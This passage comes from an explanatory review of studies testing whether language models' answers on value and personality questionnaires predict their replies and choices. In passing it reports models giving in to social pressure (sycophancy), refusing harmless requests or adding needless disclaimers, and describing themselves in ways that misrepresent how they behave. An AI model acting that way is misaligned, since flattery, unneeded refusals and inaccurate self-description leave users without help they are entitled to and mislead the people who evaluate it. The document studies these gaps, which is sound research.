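The two answers matched in more than 80% of cases for every model, although Shen and colleagues describe the gaps as substantial. F1 also makes the models look more different than they are. GPT-4o mini has an average F1 score of 0.56 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.18, but each model's two answers matched in 85% and 81% of cases, respectively. The researchers acknowledge that F1 tends to be low when one answer is much rarer than the other.

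GPT-3.5 Turbo scored low almost entirely because it nearly always picked the act that supported the value, whatever it had answered earlier, much as some people tick high numbers throughout a questionnaire. Its F1 score implies that it rejected the value in both tasks in only about 155 cases. In another 36 cases, it agreed with the value and then chose the opposing act. It therefore chose an opposing act less than 3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly made the opposite error, agreeing with a value and then choosing the act that opposed it.

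Faulty acts could explain many of the remaining mismatches. When annotators from nine of the countries checked ninety acts, they judged 88% to reflect the intended position on the value. If each act has a 12% chance of being faulty, about 23% of pairs contain at least one faulty act. If models choose at random in those pairs, the result would be mismatches in about 11% of all cases. The true figure may well be lower, since a slightly inaccurate act can still be the better match of the two.

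The scores also varied by country and topic. GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama tended to score lower for African and Asian countries than for North America and Europe. The models were imitating people from these countries, so the lower scores may mean that they did so less consistently across the two tasks, and are only weak evidence of how the models would treat users there. By topic, GPT-4o mini's scores ranged from 0.50 for leisure to 0.65 for health, and Llama's from 0.32 for religion to 0.55 for health. But leisure was GPT-3.5 Turbo's best topic, so a topic that is hard for one model may not be hard for another.

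This study, too, compares values and situations within each model. It shows that a model's answer about a value often matches its choice between two acts written to express that value. It doesn't show whether the models that agree most with a value most often choose the acts that express it.

### Tests on models from 2026

The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier. Zhang and colleagues come closest to repeating the studies on newer models, with ten that include GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Max. They compared the models' PVQ-40 ratings with their advice about 36 kinds of conflict, such as an athlete who must give up a record to help a collapsed rival. GPT-4o scored how strongly each reply expressed the two competing values.

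All ten models gave tradition and benevolence relatively more weight when choosing between actions than on the questionnaire, by averages of 0.78 and 0.64 points on the six-point scale. Nine gave conformity less weight, by an average of 0.99 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models move from broad ideals toward practical priorities in concrete conflicts.

Nearly all the models shifted in the same direction, so differences between the tasks may explain the shift. Tradition scores partly reflect religious devotion, which a chatbot's training gives it little reason to endorse. In the conflicts, tradition competes only with self-direction, stimulation and hedonism, and may often be the more responsible choice. For the questionnaire, the models were also told to compare each portrait with the "behavioral guidelines" from their training, whereas for the conflicts they were asked what the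 people involved should do.

Newer models still have similar value profiles, though less so than in the Reddit study. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on tasks in simulated software environments where two values conflicted. Security ranked among the top three values for ten of the fourteen.

Ratings predict choices better when both concern the same concrete options. In *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026), models rated possible responses to a situation one at a time and later chose between pairs of them. The study covered 35 versions of publicly downloadable models, but only 17 gave enough usable answers for this test. The typical model of these 17 chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. The results for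 ten of the 17 passed all the researchers' checks, including consistency across four collections of situations.

The order of the options also affected the choices of all 18 versions in which the researchers could properly test for it. One version's rate of choosing the first option was about 16 percentage points away from 50%. Chetvergov and colleagues therefore presented every pair in both orders, a precaution that any multiple-choice test of a model's values needs.

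## What a language model's questionnaire answers reveal about its replies and conduct

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to value questionnaires with their replies to realistic requests, rather than with their choices from a list. The study tested eight models that anyone can download: two sizes each of Google's Gemma 3, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3.

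### Value ratings and realistic replies

Each model completed the PVQ-40 and its 21-item version, the PVQ-21. The researchers then took 104 requests from chatbot conversations, Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby, each with five prewritten replies. To label the values in these replies, they used data from 681 people who had completed the PVQ-21 and rated how close the replies were to their own thinking. For example, a reply counted as expressing power if these ratings correlated at 0.30 or higher with how much people valued power.

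For the main comparison, the models didn't write anything. Song and colleagues calculated how likely each model was to produce each ready-made reply. A language model builds text from tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The logarithm of the probability of a whole reply is therefore a sum:

log P(reply) = log P(first token) + log P(second token) + … + log P(last token)

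The result is negative, and the closer it is to zero, the more likely the reply. Each value's score was the average result for the replies labeled with that value.

The two questionnaires ranked the ten values similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.74. The ranking from the replies had a correlation of only 0.31 with the PVQ-40 and 0.28 with the PVQ-21. The table shows each model's PVQ-40 result and the ranks of benevolence and power, calculated from the published scores (1 = highest of ten).

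| Model | Rank correlation, all ten values | Benevolence: PVQ-40 | Benevolence: replies | Power: PVQ-40 | Power: replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.72 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.52 | 1 (tied) | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.45 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.27 | 1 | 2 | 7 (tied) | 3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.26 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.26 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 5 |
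| Gemma 3 4B | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 30B | −0.08 | 1 (tied) | 1 | 10 | 3 |

Although average agreement was low, the questionnaire answers and replies matched well on benevolence. Every model ranked benevolence in the top three on the questionnaire, and benevolent replies were the most likely or second most likely for every model. The low ratings for power predicted replies much less well, since replies expressing power ranked as high as third in likelihood.

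However, the agreement about benevolence may only reflect the length of the replies. Every extra token makes a reply less likely, so shorter replies score higher. If each token has a probability of about 0.2, a reply of 100 tokens scores −161 and one of 120 tokens scores −193. In the larger Qwen 2.5 model, benevolent replies averaged −162 and replies expressing power averaged −198, so one additional sentence could account for the whole gap.

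When the researchers used the average per token instead, the correlations with the two questionnaires fell to −0.04 and −0.16. They prefer the sum because it gives the probability of the complete reply. But replies with different labels often answer different requests, and some requests may have more predictable answers, so neither score cleanly measures which values a model favors.

The labels are also uncertain. About 46 people rated each reply, and with so few raters an unrelated reply and value will correlate at 0.30 or more about 2% of the time. Checking 520 replies against ten values would therefore produce about 110 labels by chance, and the dataset has 286. The labels still carry some information. Labels based on half of the raters explained 8.4% of the variance in the other half's average ratings, compared with 2.3% expected by chance. They explained 2.2% of the variance in the models'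 probabilities.

People's questionnaire answers also poorly predicted how they judged single replies. After adjusting for general differences between replies and between people, the match between a person's values and a reply's label correlated at only 0.06 with how close that person found the reply to their own thinking. The weak result for models may therefore be partly due to the replies and their labels, rather than anything peculiar to models.

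### Recognizing what a question measures

Song and colleagues explain the mismatch by item transparency, meaning how easily a respondent can tell what a question measures. A portrait of someone who wants to be rich obviously concerns power, but it isn't obvious which value is measured by a reply about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend. A model that can identify the value behind a set of questions can rate them all similarly, even if its replies are not similarly consistent.

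The answers fit this account. On the PVQ-40, the value an item measured explained 53% of the variance in a model's ratings on average, compared with 23% expected by chance. For the replies, the figure was about 4%, no better than chance. When the researchers asked seven of the models whether an item measured a given value, the models' F1 scores (1 is perfect) averaged 0.69 for the PVQ-40 and 0.09 for the replies. Mislabeled replies would also lower the second score, because a model can't recognize a value that a reply doesn't express.

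A better test is to disguise the questions. The researchers rewrote the portraits so that, for example, a person who likes taking risks became one who signs up for the cliff jump while others watch. The share of variance explained by the value fell from 53% to 43%, and the correlation with the replies rose from 0.31 to 0.42. Both changes were modest, and the first was not significant (p = 0.08). But the rewriting only slightly disguised the questions, since the models' recognition score fell only from 0.70 to 0.63. Rewriting a personality questionnaire in the same way had a clearer effect, reducing the share of variance explained from 49% to 24%.

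A model could say it resembles a portrait of a helpful person because it is helpful, or because it recognizes what an assistant ought to say, and the rating doesn't show which. The answer isn't necessarily false just because the portrait is obviously about helping. People can see that too, and some of those who say they resemble it really are helpful.

### Matching the questions to the behavior

If the PVQ fails because its portraits are too general, situations built directly from the questionnaire statements should do better. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, but with four personality traits (empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness) rather than values.

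The researchers first reworded 155 statements as habits of giving advice. For instance, a statement about putting oneself in another person's shoes became one about recommending that people do so. They then wrote situations with two possible actions, one that followed a statement and one that went against it. Human reviewers checked the situations, and 2,262 remained. Each of 25 models answered every situation twenty times in its own words, and another model classified which action each reply recommended.

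All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. To avoid situations with an obviously right answer, the researchers excluded from this comparison any in which 70% or more of the people they asked agreed on an action. In one excluded situation, someone had five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland and hadn't checked their savings or work schedule. Grok 4 recommended booking it, while everyone the researchers asked preferred to wait.

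A model can rate itself low on impulsiveness and still often give impulsive advice without strictly contradicting itself. A sensible adviser may recommend thinking before acting in general, yet favor quick action in many situations written to make the choice close. The instructions also required the models to commit to one action, so they couldn't give the cautious reply of setting out both. But a model's self-rating often failed to predict whether it would give more impulsive advice than other models. This is stronger evidence against the self-ratings, because every model faced the same situations.

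Questionnaires written for people may also ask models about the wrong things. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about ways chatbots differ from one another, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. He gave each item to 25 models thirty times and kept 100 items that formed five groups, each describing a behavioral tendency rather than a value: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

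The questionnaire had excellent internal consistency, with an alpha of at least 0.93 for every group, compared with the average of 0.64 that Schwartz reports for the PVQ-40. Contreras then collected 2,500 free replies to twenty ordinary requests, and 151 people rated 300 of the replies. Across the 25 models, the models' self-ratings correlated with these human ratings at only 0.09 on average, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18.

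Models' self-ratings agreed best with people's ratings on verbosity, at 0.40, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70. For guardedness the figure was −0.14, although people's ratings were more reliable for it than for any other tendency. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, rated itself slightly less guarded than the average model, while people judged it far more guarded.

People's values correlate with single recorded acts at only about 0.2. The models' average of 0.09 falls further short than that difference suggests, because each model's behavior score combined a median of 37 ratings, which should have raised the correlation. However, 25 models are a small sample, and several come from the same developers.

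Contreras also found that self-rated responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models but only at 0.18 with ratings by people. The difference was barely significant, and he made several such comparisons. Still, a developer who relied only on the automated ratings would have thought the questionnaire worked.

### When self-reports do predict

Questions about the exact task have given the most encouraging results. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared such questions with a Big Five personality questionnaire in eleven models. The task questions were based on the theory of planned behavior, which predicts an act from a person's attitudes and intentions toward it. For a card game, for example, the questions were about how the model intended to play. Again, the study did not measure values.

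The other three tasks tested whether a model gave in to social pressure (sycophancy), how honestly it reported confidence in its answers, and whether it linked social groups with stereotypes. In some runs, the task followed the questions in the same conversation, so the model's earlier answers were part of its input. In others, the task began in a new conversation. The table gives the correlations with the narrow questions.

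| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in the card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The Big Five traits barely predicted behavior. Even in the same conversation, no trait's correlation with behavior exceeded 0.07 on any of the first three tasks.

The sycophancy result shows why the questionnaire and the task have to be in separate conversations. Models gave fairly similar self-reports whether or not the two shared a conversation, but their behavior in one arrangement was unrelated to their behavior in the other. In shared conversations, the earlier answers seem to have influenced the behavior they were supposed to predict. Only two of the eleven models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation between self-reports and behavior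 over all tasks when the conversations were separate.

For implicit bias, a stronger stated intention to avoid stereotypes was correlated with more stereotyped answers, so the self-report was misleading if taken at face value. But a stable negative correlation is as useful for prediction as a positive one, if someone has checked its direction beforehand.

These correlations compare 54 settings of the same model. The settings differed in the randomness of the output, the standing instructions, and which of two opposite policies the questions were about, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains. The high correlation for honesty therefore means that settings which changed a model's answers also tended to change its behavior. It doesn't show whether a buyer could use the answers to find the most honest of the eleven models.

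### From a high rating to a kind reply

Suppose a company wants a chatbot for a debt advice service, and one model rates benevolence highest on the PVQ-40. The company can conclude that the model will treat clients kindly only if it assumes that whatever produced the rating also shapes the replies. It must also assume that the model's idea of kindness matches the company's, and that the model will put kindness ahead of competing goals, such as getting the debt repaid. A client who asks for reassurance may need a blunt warning about losing his home, and two models with the same rating could respond very differently.

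Research on people gives reasons to doubt that a model's questionnaire answers about benevolence predict its conduct. Benevolence is a broad goal, and people who value it equally may still disagree about which acts serve it. It was also among the weakest predictors of behavior in research from 2003.

A high rating for benevolence is also too common to be informative, because all eight models in the study by Song and colleagues put it at or near the top, as most people do.

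But the analogy with people is limited, because training can change how a model describes itself without changing its advice in the same way. Contreras cites work by Salecha and others in which models gave more socially desirable answers to personality questions as they answered more of them, with shifts of up to 1.2 standard deviations.

Instructions to play a role can also shift a model's questionnaire answers without shifting its replies to match. When Song and colleagues told seven models to answer as a member of a particular group, such as people over eighty or right-wing voters, the PVQ-40 ratings mostly shifted in the direction of real differences among Europeans. On a scale where 1 means an identical pattern of shifts and 0 means no relation, the match averaged 0.60 for the ratings and −0.03 for the replies. Kocielnik and colleagues also found that assigning characters made self-reports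 more consistent between conversations but did not make behavior match them. The debt service therefore couldn't solve the problem by giving the model its role before the questionnaire.

If a company has one model answer the PVQ-40 a thousand times, it learns how consistent the model's answers are, but it still has only one respondent. It can't tell from those answers whether models with higher ratings behave better.

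The company can observe the model's behavior before using it, which employers can't do with job applicants. It can send the model 400 realistic client messages and estimate, to within about five percentage points, how often the replies are considerate. If none of 300 replies is cruel, the true rate of cruel replies to such messages is probably below 1%. Psychologists rely on questionnaires partly because they can't put the same person through the same situation hundreds of times. But sampling only covers the situations that someone thought to include, and polite replies are weak evidence of how a model will act when it can also move money or change records.

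### What questionnaires are good for

Questionnaires take much less work than these tests. The PVQ-40 needs only forty short answers, and no judge has to score them. The situations in the study by Taubenfeld and colleagues required more than 45,000 replies from each model, and about 23,000 human choices for comparison. A standard questionnaire also gives every model the same items and lets researchers compare the models' ratings with those of people in many countries.

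Questionnaire answers can show that training has changed a model. Song and colleagues compared four models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a general text predictor into an assistant. Benevolence ratings rose by an average of 1.08 points on a six-point scale. A developer who saw a similar rise between two versions of a model would have good reason to look more closely.

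The ratings are less useful for finding out what changed. Twelve comparisons covered benevolence, universalism and the personality trait of agreeableness. Questionnaire scores rose in eleven of them, but the matching scores for replies rose in seven and fell in five. The replies changed in similar ways in all four models, but not in the way the ratings did. A new version may therefore give different advice from the old one even if its ratings are steady.

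How a model describes itself can also matter in its own right. If a user asks a chatbot what it values before following its advice, a misleading answer is a fault even if the advice is good. Questionnaires are a reasonable way to study such answers.

To forecast behavior from a questionnaire, developers would first have to name the behavior, such as considerate replies to people in debt. They would then collect each model's ratings and free replies in separate conversations, vary the wording of both, and have people judge the replies without knowing the ratings. They would need to calculate the correlation across models and check that it holds for new models that played no part in designing the test. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 four times out of five takes about 85 models, and more if many are closely related. To predict the effects of an update, developers would also need to show that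 changes in ratings between versions correlate with changes in replies.

The questionnaire would also have to predict behavior better than simpler methods do. One is to assume that a new model will behave like the average of existing ones, which would have worked well in the Reddit study, where the models made nearly identical choices. Another is to send the model forty messages from clients instead of the forty questions and read its replies.
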